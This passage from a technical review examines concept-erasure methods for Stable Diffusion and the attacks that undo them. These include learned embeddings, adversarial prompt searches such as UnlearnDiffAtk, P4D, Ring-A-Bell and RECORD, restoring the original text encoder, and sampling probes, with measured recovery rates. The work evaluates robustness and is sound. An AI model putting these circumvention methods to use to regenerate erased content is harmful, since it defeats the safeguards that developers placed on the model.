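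This is a serious objection, and the original work on textual inversion supports it. The method is meant to make a frozen model draw things it has no word for. Gal and colleagues found that a single learned embedding reproduced objects more faithfully than captions of up to 30 words. In the Concept Inversion results, too, the example pictures evidently contributed something, if only a sharper description than the name provides. Raters gave the recovered styles higher scores than the unedited model's imitations, and ESD with a learned embedding produced recognisable churches more often (87.4%) than the unedited model did from the word "church" (79.6%).

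Pham and colleagues anticipated the problem and ran two controls. In one, they tried textual inversion on the unedited model with four film characters. They searched LAION-5B, a huge public collection of captioned images, to estimate how well the training data covered each character. Sonic and Miles Morales turned up many times, Gwen Stacy rarely and Spider-Man 2099 not at all. Textual inversion worked much worse for Gwen Stacy and Spider-Man 2099.

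The other, cleaner control used two small diffusion models trained from scratch on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. One model's training data contained no zeros, so it served as a never-trained reference (a model trained without the concept in question). Textual inversion produced worse zeros with it than with the model trained on all ten digits.

Both results are in the expected direction, but Pham and colleagues show them only as sample pictures, so there is no detection rate to compare with the 57.94%. The film characters are a loose test because nobody controlled what the model learned. Pham and colleagues explain the absence of Spider-Man 2099 by the release date of a film, but the character has been in comics since 1992. The digit model is well controlled but tiny, and nine digits offer few parts from which to build a tenth. Stable Diffusion's training data, by contrast, is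 full of lorries, hoppers and hydraulic arms, and a well-chosen vector might combine these into a passable garbage truck even if the data contained no garbage trucks.

The study lacks a control generator of Stable Diffusion's size, trained without garbage trucks and attacked with the same 30 pictures. If that generator drew a garbage truck in 15% of images, most of ESD's 57.0% would reflect an ability that survived the edit. If it drew one in 50% of images, the 57.0% would be almost no evidence that the ability survived.

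The results for faces are, I think, a better answer to the objection than either control.

Gal and colleagues wrote that textual inversion struggled with precise shapes and did not preserve a person's identity well enough to cause concern. *Photoswap* (2023) also reports weak results on human faces and suggests that one embedding has too little capacity for them. Yet Concept Inversion recovered the two actors in 62.7% of images, averaged over the five weight-editing methods. If a single vector can't encode an unfamiliar face, most of the detail in these faces probably came from the model's weights. This inference is uncertain because a celebrity detector chooses from a fixed list and may accept a rough likeness.

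Differences between erased models also suggest that the learned embeddings don't get the concept entirely from the example pictures. If they did, similar searches should succeed about equally often on any model that still draws well. But Lu and colleagues later recovered concepts in 71.2% of images from UCE models and only 0.6% from models edited by gradient ascent, which could still draw many other things.

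In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2024), Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues later searched for starting noise instead of a learned word, and reconstructed given pictures of erased concepts with models from nine erasure methods. The noise itself could supply the picture's information, which is a bigger worry here than with embeddings because the noise consists of 16,384 numbers, exactly as many as the compressed picture. They therefore also checked how probable the recovered noise was under random sampling, and found that its likelihoods overlapped with those for unrelated photographs. This check makes the result more informative than reconstruction alone, but it isn't a comparison with a model that never learned the concept.

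*Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) avoids the problem by studying erased concepts that reappear under ordinary random noise, with no optimisation. A prompt that looks safe in one test can produce the concept from another random start, and nothing in that procedure could introduce the concept from outside the model.

Concept Inversion refutes the claim about circumvention in ESD's abstract even if the learned embedding supplies the erased concept, because a user with the weights still gets the pictures. The objection matters only for the claim about permanent removal, which depends on where the information came from.

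### Input filtering

Pham and colleagues interpret their results as input filtering, meaning that an erased model suppresses the concept when given its name or related text but can still produce it from other inputs. Their most direct evidence is that embeddings for Van Gogh's style learned on erased models also produced the style in the original Stable Diffusion 1.4.

Transfer does not resolve the smuggling objection, since a vector that carried a complete description of the style would work in both models. But it does help show how the attack recovers the concept. An edit could move a concept to new embeddings that meant nothing in the original model, or it could block the usual embeddings and leave other existing ones open. An embedding that works in both models suggests the second. In the 2023 version, Pham and colleagues nevertheless took transfer as evidence that erasure was "merely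 remapping the concept in token space". In the same passage of the ICLR version, they write instead that "some degree of input filtering is occurring", which fits the evidence better, though that evidence consists of sample pictures for one style.

Transfer from the original model to erased ones is much less reliable. In *Probing Unlearned Diffusion Models*, Han, Yang and colleagues (2024) argue that embeddings learned on the original model are likely to fail on erased ones because the search tends to settle close to the embedding of the concept's name, the region that most erasure methods target. To get around this, they worked on a copy of the original model, alternately finding an embedding and erasing it. This pushes the search towards embeddings farther from the name, which do work on several erased models. An attacker can therefore prepare such an embedding without access to the erased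 model.

A concept seems to have a limited number of embeddings that can recover it. *SuMa* (2025) repeats textual inversion on Stable Diffusion 1.4, blocking each embedding it finds before searching for the next. The first four embeddings still carried a lot of information about the concept, but by the fifth, golf balls and Van Gogh's style had largely disappeared. Removing the whole subspace spanned by the first three embeddings also disabled the later ones. If this holds more generally, the early methods failed partly because they blocked too small a region.

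*Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) tries to combine two safeguards and finds that steering with a written description of the unwanted concept stops working properly on erased models. Replacing the text with a learned embedding restores the effect. This further supports the view that the edit cuts the link between the words and the concept but leaves the concept reachable through other vectors.

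Still, the results don't match a pure filter, which would leave everything else in the model alone and let the right embedding restore the original detection rate. ESD also damaged other classes of object, and the attack restored some concepts only in part. The unedited model drew recognisable golf balls in 96.2% of images, but the attack reached only 28.6% on ESD and 18.6% on UCE. Either the search missed a better embedding or the edits reduced the ability to draw golf balls, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two.

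The results support a weaker version of this reading well. In 34 of the 50 combinations of five weight-editing methods and ten objects, the detector rate after the attack was at least half the unedited model's rate (in one of the 34, it was already that high before the attack). In most cases, the edit blocked the concept's name but probably left much of the model's ability to draw it intact. This remains uncertain because no one has measured how often the same search succeeds on a large model that never learned the concept.

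Concept Inversion has since become a regular robustness test. *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) uses it alongside two adversarial-prompt attacks. For objects, the embedding is learned from 30 generated images.

In an appendix, Pham and colleagues restate the filtering idea in terms of probability. Write P(x | y) for the chance that the model produces image x from input y. Erasure methods lower this chance for a few inputs, such as the concept's name. The overall chance of the image is a sum over all inputs:

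P(x) = Σ P(x | y) · P(y)

*Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods for Text-to-Image Generative Models* suggests that a robust method should lower P(x), the probability of generating an image x regardless of the prompt, which is also where ESD's derivation starts. But nobody can calculate P(x) in practice, and because it is an average over inputs, it could be very low even if a rare input reliably produces the image. As a practical step, the paper suggests training the model against adversarial inputs. It warns that this would probably make the model's images worse, since the erased models that best resisted Concept Inversion sometimes produced artefacts or pictures that didn't match the prompt.

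## Adversarial prompts and the erasers trained to resist them

An adversarial prompt, unlike a learned embedding, is text that anyone can type into a website. Three methods for finding such prompts, UnlearnDiffAtk, P4D and Ring-A-Bell, appeared in the autumn of 2023. Before the end of that year, researchers were running similar searches during erasure to train the erased model to resist adversarial prompts.

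### The erased model as its own classifier

In *To Generate or Not?*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023) introduced UnlearnDiffAtk. They assume an attacker who has the erased model's weights but changes only the prompt, by adding three to five tokens in front of it. The attacker also needs a target image that shows the erased concept.

The search uses the fact that a diffusion model can also classify pictures. Add noise to a photograph of a church, and the model will usually estimate that noise better with the caption "church" than with the caption "dog". Write err(c) for the average squared error of the noise estimate when the caption is c. If all captions are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives the probability that c is the right caption for image x:

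p(c | x) ≈ exp(−err(c)) / Σ exp(−err(cⱼ))

The attacker wants a prompt c′ that the erased model itself would rate as the most probable caption for the target image. This seems to require a comparison with every rival caption. But the rivals stay the same throughout the search, so their terms add up to a constant K:

p(c′ | x) = 1 / (1 + K · exp(err(c′)))

The attacker controls only err(c′), and lowering it always raises the probability. The whole search therefore comes down to one denoising error:

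minimise over c′: E ‖n − ε(z, c′)‖²

Here n is the noise added to the target image and z is the noisy latent. Zhang and colleagues reach this objective through an upper bound, but the step is exact when the rivals are fixed. Concept Inversion uses the same objective but can use any vector, whereas UnlearnDiffAtk must end up with real tokens from the vocabulary.

That restriction weakens the objection that the attack, rather than the model, supplies the concept. With a vocabulary of about 49,000 tokens, each token carries less than 16 bits of information, so five carry less than 80, which is too few to describe what a garbage truck looks like. The extra tokens might point to something related that the model can still draw, but the rest of the prompt usually names the erased object. If a few odd tokens in front of "garbage truck" bring the truck back, nearly all the detail in the picture must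 come from the model's weights.

P4D searches for a prompt that makes the erased model's noise estimate match the original model's estimate for the concept's name. The attacker therefore has to run both models. This is easy when the original is Stable Diffusion 1.4, which anyone can download, but impossible if a company never released the unedited version. UnlearnDiffAtk doesn't need the original model, even to produce its target image. When Zhang and colleagues used target images from Stable Diffusion 2.1, the attack worked as well on churches as before. UnlearnDiffAtk took about 31 minutes per object prompt on one GPU, compared with 44 for P4D.

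Ring-A-Bell creates its prompts without access to either image model. It compares the text encoder's output for prompts with and without the concept, averages the differences to get a direction for the concept, and evolves a prompt whose encoding is shifted in that direction. *M-ErasureBench* (Weng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) tested it on models with one of ten common classes erased, such as aeroplanes or cats. For ESD, a detector found the erased class in 26.5% of images from ordinary prompts and 66.7% of images from Ring-A-Bell's prompts. For UCE, the rates were 18.5% and 36.9%. An attacker who has only a public text encoder and can submit prompts to the model can undo a good part of both edits.

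### Rates with and without the attack

For each object, Zhang and colleagues had a language model write 50 prompts and checked that the unedited model drew the object from them. For Van Gogh, they used 50 prompts in the style of the ESD paper. The table gives the share of prompts for which a classifier's top prediction was the erased concept.

| Erased concept | ESD, no attack | ESD, P4D | ESD, UnlearnDiffAtk | Forget-Me-Not, no attack | Forget-Me-Not, UnlearnDiffAtk |
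|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Church | 14% | 56% | 60% | 52% | 96% |
| Parachute | 4% | 48% | 54% | 46% | 100% |
| Tench | 2% | 28% | 36% | 42% | 100% |
| Garbage truck | 2% | 20% | 24% | 40% | 98% |
| Van Gogh's style | 2% | 30% | 32% | 10% | 56% |

The attack columns include prompts that worked without any attack. For churches, 7 of the 50 prompts already defeated ESD. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded with another 23 and P4D with another 21, so there is little reason to prefer one attack to the other. The style figures depend heavily on how strictly a match is defined. If Van Gogh only has to be among the classifier's top three predictions out of 129 styles, prompts defeat ESD 16% of the time without an attack and 76% with one.

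The baseline without an attack isn't quite the right comparison, because a search gets many tries and an ordinary prompt gets one. If each try had an independent 2% chance of success, 40 tries would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%. Zhang and colleagues did run a control with random extra text and the same number of tries, though only for explicit content. ESD's rate there was 20% without an attack, 58% with random text and 76% with UnlearnDiffAtk. About two thirds of the rise therefore needed no optimisation at all. (A second control varied the starting noise, but its rate is an average over tries, so it can't be compared directly with the others.)

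This makes UnlearnDiffAtk look less impressive as a search method and ESD look more fragile. If random words are often enough to get past the erasure, ESD must be blocking only prompts close to the concept's name. A real attacker can also try many times.

### Four church rates for one method

The 14% for churches is one of four published detector rates for ESD without an attack. The other three are 54.2% from Gandikota and colleagues, 0.8% from Pham and colleagues, and 20.2% from Beerens, Richardson and colleagues (2025) in *On the Vulnerability of Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*.

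The first two groups ran nearly the same test, with 500 images from a single template, and their unedited models scored similarly (73.8% and 79.6%). Most of the gap between 54.2% and 0.8% must therefore come from differences in the erased models, since Pham and colleagues trained their own. Zhang and colleagues used 50 varied prompts instead of a template and had 7 successes. The 95% interval runs from about 6% to 27%, so their result is compatible with 20.2% but not with 54.2% or 0.8%. Beerens and colleagues tested erased models that another group had published and used a different detector, in which Stable Diffusion 2.1 picks the best label from a list of about 50.

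Nobody has changed these factors one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown. But the church rate evidently varies between models called "ESD", so a rate under attack can be interpreted only by comparing it with the baseline from the same study.

### A similarity score that favours the weaker eraser

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DuMo*, wanted a single number to show how well a method removes one artist's style while sparing others. They measured the average LPIPS between the original and edited models' pictures on prompts for the erased artist, then subtracted the average on prompts for other artists. Higher is better. For Van Gogh, the results were:

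- ESD-x: 0.40 − 0.26 = 0.14
- UCE: 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.20

UCE erases better than ESD by this measure. But when Zhang and colleagues tested both methods without an attack, their classifier's top prediction was Van Gogh for 62% of UCE's images and 2% of ESD's. With an attack, the figures rose to 94% and 32%.

This comparison isn't controlled. Han and colleagues used 20 prompts per artist, while Zhang and colleagues used 50 for Van Gogh alone, and the erased models may have differed as much as the ESD church models did. Still, Beerens and colleagues found a similar gap with another detector, 52.8% for UCE and 3.4% for ESD. Their erased models came from the UnlearnDiffAtk group, so their result tests the classifier more than the models.

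The subtraction explains the reversal. ESD-x changed the Van Gogh pictures more than UCE did, and it scores lower only because it also changed other artists' pictures. An edit that altered Van Gogh pictures by 0.20 and nothing else would tie with UCE, however much of the brushwork survived. The combined score rewards selective edits, which is useful, but it doesn't measure whether the style is gone. For Rembrandt, the method SPM got the second-best score of five, 0.352, yet Han and colleagues judged from the pictures that it had not removed his style completely.

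### Rewording without a search

Many erased models still produce the erased concept when a prompt is reworded, even without adversarial optimisation. *Receler* (Huang, Chang et al., 2023) erased ten classes and tested each with the template "A photo of" plus the class name, then with 50 prompts written by ChatGPT. One of the aeroplane prompts describes a stealth bomber without using the word "airplane". A detector found the erased class in 17.1% of ESD's images with the template and 39.9% with the rewordings. For UCE, the rate rose from 17.1% to 42.4%. The unedited model's rate fell from 96.1% to 87.9%, so the rise isn't due to more effective prompts.

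*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) made this kind of test systematic. Its benchmark, SEE, combines 79 everyday objects with sizes, colours and materials in every combination, giving 64 prompts per object and 5,056 in all. After erasing "car", for example, the researchers asked for a red car or a small red metallic car. A CLIP-based classifier found the erased object in 92.7% of the unedited model's images. For the edited models, the rate was between 23.1% and 34.4%, and it rose as the prompts moved further from the bare name.

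Erasing a broad category did not stop models from generating its members. With "vehicle" erased, prompts for cars, buses and their variants still produced vehicles in 91.6% to 95.4% of images, compared with 95.7% for the unedited model. Erasure worked best on household items, but the rate there was still between 57% and 62%.

It is debatable whether a car counts as a failure when the instruction was to erase "vehicle". Someone who asks to erase vehicles presumably means cars too, but most of these methods receive only the word. The red car is more clearly a failure. In describing SEE, Saha and colleagues write that the study leaves out fine-tuning methods, but its tables include ESD and AdvUnlearn, which both fine-tune.

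### Training against the attack

In adversarial training, the developer searches for an input that makes the model generate the erased concept, trains the model to resist that input, and searches again. The details vary a good deal between methods.

**Receler** leaves the original weights alone and adds a small module, an eraser, after each cross-attention layer. Together the modules amount to 0.37% of the noise predictor's size. The eraser learns ESD's target, the noise estimate that points away from the concept. Between updates, a search looks for vectors v that undo its work when they follow the concept's own embedding c:

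minimise over v: E ‖ε_erased(z, [c; v]) − ε_original(z, c)‖²

This is P4D's objective with free vectors in place of tokens. The eraser then trains against the v it found. Another term penalizes changes to parts of the picture where the original model's attention to the concept's name is low.

**AdvUnlearn** (2024), from the group behind UnlearnDiffAtk, also alternates attack and erasure, but it edits the text encoder rather than the noise predictor. An extra training term on harmless prompts limits the damage to other images.

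**RECE** (2024) starts from UCE's one-step solution for the cross-attention matrices. It then finds the embedding that would best recreate the concept in the edited model, again without iterative training, and erases that too. It repeats these two steps.

**STEREO** (2024) works in two stages. The first alternates between finding a learned embedding and erasing it, solely to collect attacks. The second returns to the original model and erases the whole collection at once, which is meant to do less damage than many successive edits.

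Receler has the clearest account of what adversarial training adds, because Huang and colleagues switched its parts on and off:

| Version | Erased class, reworded prompts (lower is better) | Other classes (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 39.4% | 75.2% |
| Eraser alone | 34.9% | 77.4% |
| Eraser and penalty | 26.3% | 79.8% |
| Eraser and adversarial training | 20.9% | 76.2% |
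| All three | 17.6% | 82.1% |

Adversarial training alone improved robustness by 14 points and reduced performance on other classes by about one point. Combined with the penalty, it did no measurable damage to other classes, though the finished model still generated them less reliably than the unedited one (87.9%). Under P4D, the erased class appeared in 13.7% of Receler's images, compared with 48.1% of ESD's and 53.8% of UCE's. Ring-A-Bell still succeeded 59.2% of the time on violent content, which is a vaguer target than a class of object.

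In the SEE tests, RECE had a rate of 23.1% on the erased object, down from 30.0% for UCE, its starting point, but its accuracy on everything else fell by more, from 66.9% to 57.6%. AdvUnlearn reduced ESD's rate from 32.8% to 24.7% with no further loss of accuracy on other objects. Neither method helped with broad categories. After erasing "vehicle", RECE's rate was 95.4% and AdvUnlearn's was 93.2%. Training on hostile inputs near a concept's name evidently doesn't extend the erasure to members of the category, such as buses.

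### Inputs the training missed

Weng and colleagues compared Receler with ESD and UCE on several kinds of input. The table gives the share of images in which a detector found the erased class, averaged over ten classes.

| Input | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| Ring-A-Bell prompts | 66.7% | 36.9% | 14.8% |
| Embeddings learned on the unedited model | 41.2% | 35.7% | 12.4% |
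| Embeddings learned on the erased model | 91.1% | 90.4% | 56.0% |
| Inverted pictures, blank prompt | 92.9% | 94.9% | 94.4% |

Neither Ring-A-Bell nor embeddings prepared on the unedited model weakened Receler's erasure, which is useful for a service that accepts only text or ready-made embeddings. But a fresh search on the erased model raised the rate to 56.0%, even though Receler had trained against learned vectors. Those vectors were placed next to the concept's name, while the new search did not have that restriction.

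Each of these embeddings came from a single picture, so the smuggling objection applies with some force. The two rows of embeddings partly answer it. Both searches had the same pictures and the same room to store detail, and only the search on the erased model got through. If the embeddings simply carried a description of a cat, those from the unedited model should have worked too. (They could have leaned on the model's existing idea of a cat, which Receler blocks, so the argument isn't airtight.)

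The last row is much weaker evidence. Inverting a picture means running generation backwards to find its starting noise, which can carry the picture's information, as in Rusanovsky and colleagues' reconstructions. With a blank prompt, the model mostly has to reverse its own steps, and a model that had never seen a cat might manage that too. The stronger evidence is that the class still appeared in over half the images when the prompt named it, giving the eraser something to react to.

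Their remedy finds the parts of the picture where the concept is forming and replaces them with fresh noise. It cut ESD's figure from 92.9% to 35.1% and Receler's from 94.4% to 42.2%. But it runs during generation, so anyone with the code can leave it out, as they can with the filters that concept erasure was supposed to improve on.

AdvUnlearn's resistance turned out to depend on the search. Beerens and colleagues wrote a new attack, RECORD, with the same objective as P4D. It changes one token at a time and keeps a change only if it brings the erased model closer to the original. They generated 500 images for each test of AdvUnlearn:

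| Erased concept | No attack | UnlearnDiffAtk | P4D | RECORD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Church | 1.6% | 1.4% | 7.0% | 57.0% |
| Parachute | 0.2% | 1.2% | 2.0% | 35.6% |
| Garbage truck | 0.2% | 0.2% | 34.2% | 50.0% |
| Van Gogh's style | 0.8% | 2.8% | 2.8% | 33.0% |

P4D and RECORD have the same objective, so the difference between 7.0% and 57.0% for churches comes only from how well each method searches.

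The UnlearnDiffAtk column should be read with some caution. In the same study, UnlearnDiffAtk brought churches back in 4.8% of ESD's images, which is lower than the 20.2% without any attack and far below the 60% that its inventors reported. Beerens and colleagues gave each attack 64 tokens to optimise. They started UnlearnDiffAtk with the target prompt in the first few tokens and left the rest open, whereas its inventors kept a full prompt about the object and added only three tokens. Beerens and colleagues also calculated the success rate over images, while the inventors calculated it over prompts and included those that needed no attack. Any eraser looks strong when the attack is run in unfavourable conditions, and a reader who saw only the 1.4% could not tell that this had happened.

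Only ScissorHands resisted RECORD, which produced churches in just 8.6% of images from the edited models and parachutes in 2.0%. Beerens and colleagues attribute this to the damage that ScissorHands does to image quality in general. Similarly, the Forget-Me-Not models that resisted Concept Inversion drew unrelated things badly. Given these results, Beerens and colleagues' conclusion that erased models can "always" be made to produce the concept is too strong.

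AdvUnlearn has a more basic weakness if its weights are released, because it leaves Stable Diffusion's noise predictor unchanged. Beerens and colleagues bypassed the text encoder and optimised its output directly, which brought churches back in 96.6% of images. They note that an output that works is bound to exist. An attacker doesn't need to search for one, because the original text encoder is public and putting it back restores the original model. In this respect AdvUnlearn resembles the imaginary model that only blocks the name "Van Gogh", although AdvUnlearn blocks a far wider range of text.

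### What passing a known attack proves

Researchers who defend image classifiers have already faced this problem. Many of their defences did well against the adversarial examples of their day, which are pictures with small changes that make a classifier give the wrong answer. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine newly accepted defences. Seven worked mainly by denying attackers useful gradients, the signals that show how to change the picture. When the researchers adapted their attacks to this, six of the seven defences failed completely and one failed in part. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) used adapted attacks to defeat thirteen more defences, even though their designers had tried to test them against such attacks.

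An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence. A low success rate from an older attack may mean that no hostile input exists, or only that the defence stops that attack from finding one. Embeddings prepared on the unedited model are a non-adaptive test of Receler and give 12.4%, while adaptive embeddings, learned on Receler itself, give 56.0%.

An eraser's score against the attack it trained on is even weaker evidence, because the eraser has already practised against that attack. The training is still useful. The two defences that Athalye and colleagues found free of the gradient problem both used adversarial training, and Receler, at 56.0%, is clearly harder to break than ESD, at 91.1%. But the weakness of such a score is a reason to report the result as a degree of resistance to a stated search, along with the effort that went into the search, rather than as removal.

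*Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* has a definition that makes the limitation explicit. For an erased model and a set 𝒜 of attacks, the worst case is the highest success rate that any attack in the set achieves:

R = max over attacks in 𝒜 of the attack success rate

Adding an attack to the set can raise R but never lower it. For the same AdvUnlearn church model, R is 7.0% if 𝒜 contains UnlearnDiffAtk and P4D, 57.0% when RECORD is added, and at least 96.6% with the direct search on the text encoder's output. The measured R is thus only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve. The same work also adds an attack that keeps the prompt fixed and optimises the starting noise, and reports that it brings back concepts erased by eight methods. However, its summary of its own eraser gives the lowest average success rate under five attacks,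 and an average can hide one attack that works every time.

The paper also warns of the opposite mistake, in which an attack scores well by fooling the detector. For example, a classifier can label a picture a church when a person wouldn't. The risk is smaller for UnlearnDiffAtk, P4D and RECORD than for a search guided by the detector, because all three aim at a denoising target. Some risk remains, so someone should still look at the pictures.

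A mathematical proof of robustness wouldn't depend on particular attacks. Fu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, offer one for their method, SCORE. They train the model until its outputs are statistically independent of whether the prompt contains the concept, and conclude that no adversarial prompt can then recover it. This doesn't follow, because independence over one collection of prompts doesn't guarantee it for prompts outside that collection. Independence also doesn't show that the concept is gone, since a model meant to forget garbage trucks would meet the condition if it drew one for every prompt. In Fu and colleagues' own experiment, 2.3% of adversarial rewordings still worked, and they list as a limitation that new paraphrases may bring back traces of a concept.

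## Seven erasers under several probes: when the scores and the attacks disagree

The attacks so far mostly search for text, or for a vector that stands in for text. In their 2025 NeurIPS study, Lu and colleagues added tests that keep the original prompt and change something else about the generation. They applied seven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4, for ten objects and three art styles, and generated more than 100,000 images. One group trained all the models, so the comparison avoids the problem with the four church rates for ESD, which came from different versions of the method.

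### Steering away or destroying

Lu and colleagues propose two accounts of what an edit can do. In guidance-based avoidance, the model can still draw a garbage truck, but the prompt no longer leads it there. In destruction-based removal, the model becomes less likely to draw a garbage truck whatever the prompt. Bayes' rule, written with the gradients that a diffusion model estimates, separates the two:

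∇log P(x | c) = ∇log P(x) + ∇log P(c | x)

The first term on the right corresponds to the network's estimate with an empty prompt. The second is the prompt's contribution, which classifier-free guidance scales. Avoidance changes the second term, and destruction changes the first. An ordinary prompt tests only the sum of the two terms, so either kind of edit can make the concept appear erased.

Five of the seven methods are ESD-x, ESD-u, UCE, RECE and STEREO, the last two of which also erase inputs that would bring the concept back. The other two work from pictures of the concept. Gradient ascent runs training backwards, changing the weights so that the network gets worse at estimating the noise in 500 pictures of the concept. Long runs ruin the whole model, so Lu and colleagues stopped after 60 updates for most concepts and after only 10 for garbage trucks and English springer spaniels. Task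 Vector trains a copy of the model on the concept, then moves the original weights θ in the opposite direction:

θ_erased = θ − 1.75 · (θ_trained − θ)

Lu and colleagues also tracked the erasure by prompting with the concept's name at increasing edit strengths. Gradient ascent and Task Vector gradually degraded the concept and turned it into something similar. With ESD, the change was abrupt and the replacement pictures varied widely. Lu and colleagues associate the gradual pattern with destruction and the abrupt one with avoidance, but they don't treat the division as absolute.

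### Scores on the name and recovery by textual inversion

The table gives Lu and colleagues' results for the usual scores and two known attacks, ordered by how often textual inversion brought the concept back. They learned each embedding from 100 images.

| Method | CLIP score, concept's name | Detector rate, concept's name | Detector rate, textual inversion | Detector rate, UnlearnDiffAtk | Accuracy on unrelated concepts |
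|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 24.3 | 0.6% | 0.6% | 6.5% | 52.2% |
| Task Vector | 23.1 | 2.2% | 6.2% | 10.3% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 19.6 | 0.0% | 6.3% | 3.7% | 52.8% |
| ESD-u | 20.9 | 1.0% | 31.8% | 16.6% | 70.4% |
| RECE | 21.2 | 4.0% | 58.2% | 7.2% | 71.7% |
| ESD-x | 21.1 | 3.6% | 65.9% | 21.0% | 71.3% |
| UCE | 22.4 | 4.4% | 71.2% | 26.8% | 75.0% |

Judged by CLIP scores alone, gradient ascent is the worst of the seven erasers, because its images match the concept's name most closely, and ESD-u is the second-best eraser. But textual inversion recovered the concept in 0.6% of gradient ascent's images and 31.8% of ESD-u's.

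Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree. Rank the n methods by each score, and call the difference between a method's two ranks d:

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The result is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. For the CLIP score and the textual inversion rate, the squared rank differences add up to 74, so ρ = 1 − 444/336 = −0.32. For the ordinary detector rate and the textual inversion rate, they add up to 12, so ρ = 0.79.

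So the CLIP score ranks these methods in the wrong order. The detector gets the order roughly right but understates the gaps. UCE and Task Vector are about two points apart on ordinary prompts (4.4% and 2.2%) but 65 points apart under textual inversion (71.2% and 6.2%).

With only seven methods, two unrelated rankings would produce a correlation at least as far from zero as −0.32 about half the time, and one at least as far as 0.79 about one time in twenty. Task Vector and STEREO differ by only 0.1 points under textual inversion, and swapping them would change the two correlations to −0.14 and 0.89. Leaving out gradient ascent would change the CLIP correlation to 0.09. The detector rates also cover only the ten objects, whereas the CLIP scores include the three styles. The CLIP score was of very little use for predicting which of these models would resist the attack, but these results don't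 justify treating a bad score as a good sign.

The replacement pictures probably explain why. If gradient ascent turns a garbage truck into some other large vehicle, the detector doesn't classify the picture as a garbage truck, but its CLIP similarity to "garbage truck" is still fairly high. ESD's varied replacements are further from the name and score lower. When almost none of the pictures show the concept, the CLIP score mainly measures how far the substitutes are from it. On the pictures from textual inversion, which often do show a garbage truck, the CLIP score orders the methods almost exactly as the detector does (ρ = 0.96), so the choice of prompts is a bigger problem than the choice of score.

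The two attacks also give partly different results. Under UnlearnDiffAtk, RECE looks about as robust as gradient ascent (7.2% and 6.5%), but textual inversion recovers the concept from RECE's models 58.2% of the time. A developer who tested RECE only with adversarial prompts would badly underestimate how often someone with the weights could recover the concept.

### What robustness cost

Accuracy on unrelated concepts predicts the textual inversion rate better than any other measure in the table, with a rank correlation of 0.93. The methods that did the least damage to unrelated concepts were the easiest to undo. Gradient ascent and STEREO resisted attack well, but their models drew unrelated concepts correctly only about half the time, compared with 75.0% for UCE.

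General damage to the robust models could explain part of this pattern, but not all of it. Gradient ascent's models drew unrelated concepts 70% as often as UCE's, but textual inversion succeeded on them less than a hundredth as often, so something specific to the erased concept has evidently changed. None of the seven methods combined strong resistance to attacks with good preservation of other concepts, so a developer would still have to decide whether the resistance is worth the damage.

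### Tests that keep the original prompt

The other probes keep the concept's name in the prompt and help the erased model produce the concept in some other way. The table shows detector rates from Lu and colleagues for six of the methods.

| Method | Inpainting | Completion after 5 steps | Completion after 10 steps | Added noise | Classifier guidance | Guidance and noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
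| Gradient ascent | 61.7% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 2.7% | 3.7% | 4.1% |
| Task Vector | 66.8% | 2.4% | 6.1% | 11.0% | 30.2% | 35.1% |
| STEREO | 63.8% | 3.2% | 21.2% | 1.1% | 5.8% | 20.3% |
| RECE | 68.2% | 36.5% | 45.4% | 13.0% | 33.3% | 36.7% |
| ESD-x | 69.1% | 37.8% | 54.8% | 30.7% | 47.8% | 73.3% |
| UCE | 69.1% | 42.7% | 62.1% | 21.9% | 45.6% | 75.6% |

**Inpainting** gives the model a picture of the concept with a blank square in the middle and asks it to fill the gap. The detector rates look alarming for every method, not far below the unedited model's 77.7%, but the square covers only 19% of the picture. The detector is run on the whole result, so about four fifths of its input is the original picture, whatever the erased model painted in the middle. The missing control is the detector rate for the same pictures with the square left grey.

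Lu and colleagues computed the CLIP score on the filled square alone, to keep the surroundings from inflating it, and those scores are more informative. The unedited model scored 29.5, UCE 26.9, Task Vector 25.9, gradient ascent 24.8 and STEREO 22.7. They highlight Task Vector, which resisted both attacks on the text input but still painted recognisable parts of erased objects when it was given the rest.

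In **completion**, the original model runs the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps, and the erased model finishes the image from the resulting latent. That latent already carries information about the concept, since early steps settle much of a picture's layout. But it doesn't guarantee that the object will appear. When the original model ran 5 steps, UCE's models finished the object in 42.7% of images and gradient ascent's in 1.1%.

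However, the gradient ascent model can't stand in for a model that was never trained on trucks, because its training made it bad at denoising exactly these pictures. It may ruin a half-made truck that a never-trained model would have finished from the outline. The amount of help also matters a lot, since STEREO rose from 3.2% to 21.2% with five more steps.

**Added noise** makes the generation wander more. Each step normally removes part of the estimated noise ε̂ from the latent z. The probe then adds back more fresh noise n than usual:

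z′ = (z − a · ε̂) + η · n

Here a sets how much of the estimate the step removes, and η is the strength of the fresh noise. Lu and colleagues generated 24 versions for every prompt with different settings and used CLIP to pick the one most like the concept. Because of this selection, the 30.7% in the table doesn't by itself prove that extra noise makes any single image more likely to show the concept. If each ordinary image from ESD-x had an independent 3.6% chance of showing it, at least one of 24 would do so 59% of the time. This calculation is only rough, because CLIP won't always pick the right image and attempts with one prompt aren't independent.

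In the same experiment, switching from the usual deterministic sampler to DDPM, a standard sampler that adds a moderate amount of noise at each step, raised the rates from close to zero to 20.4% for ESD-x, 16.9% for UCE and 13.0% for ESD-u. This result is less dramatic but more troubling, because many people choose a noisy sampler for ordinary reasons and a developer can't treat it as an attack that only an expert would attempt.

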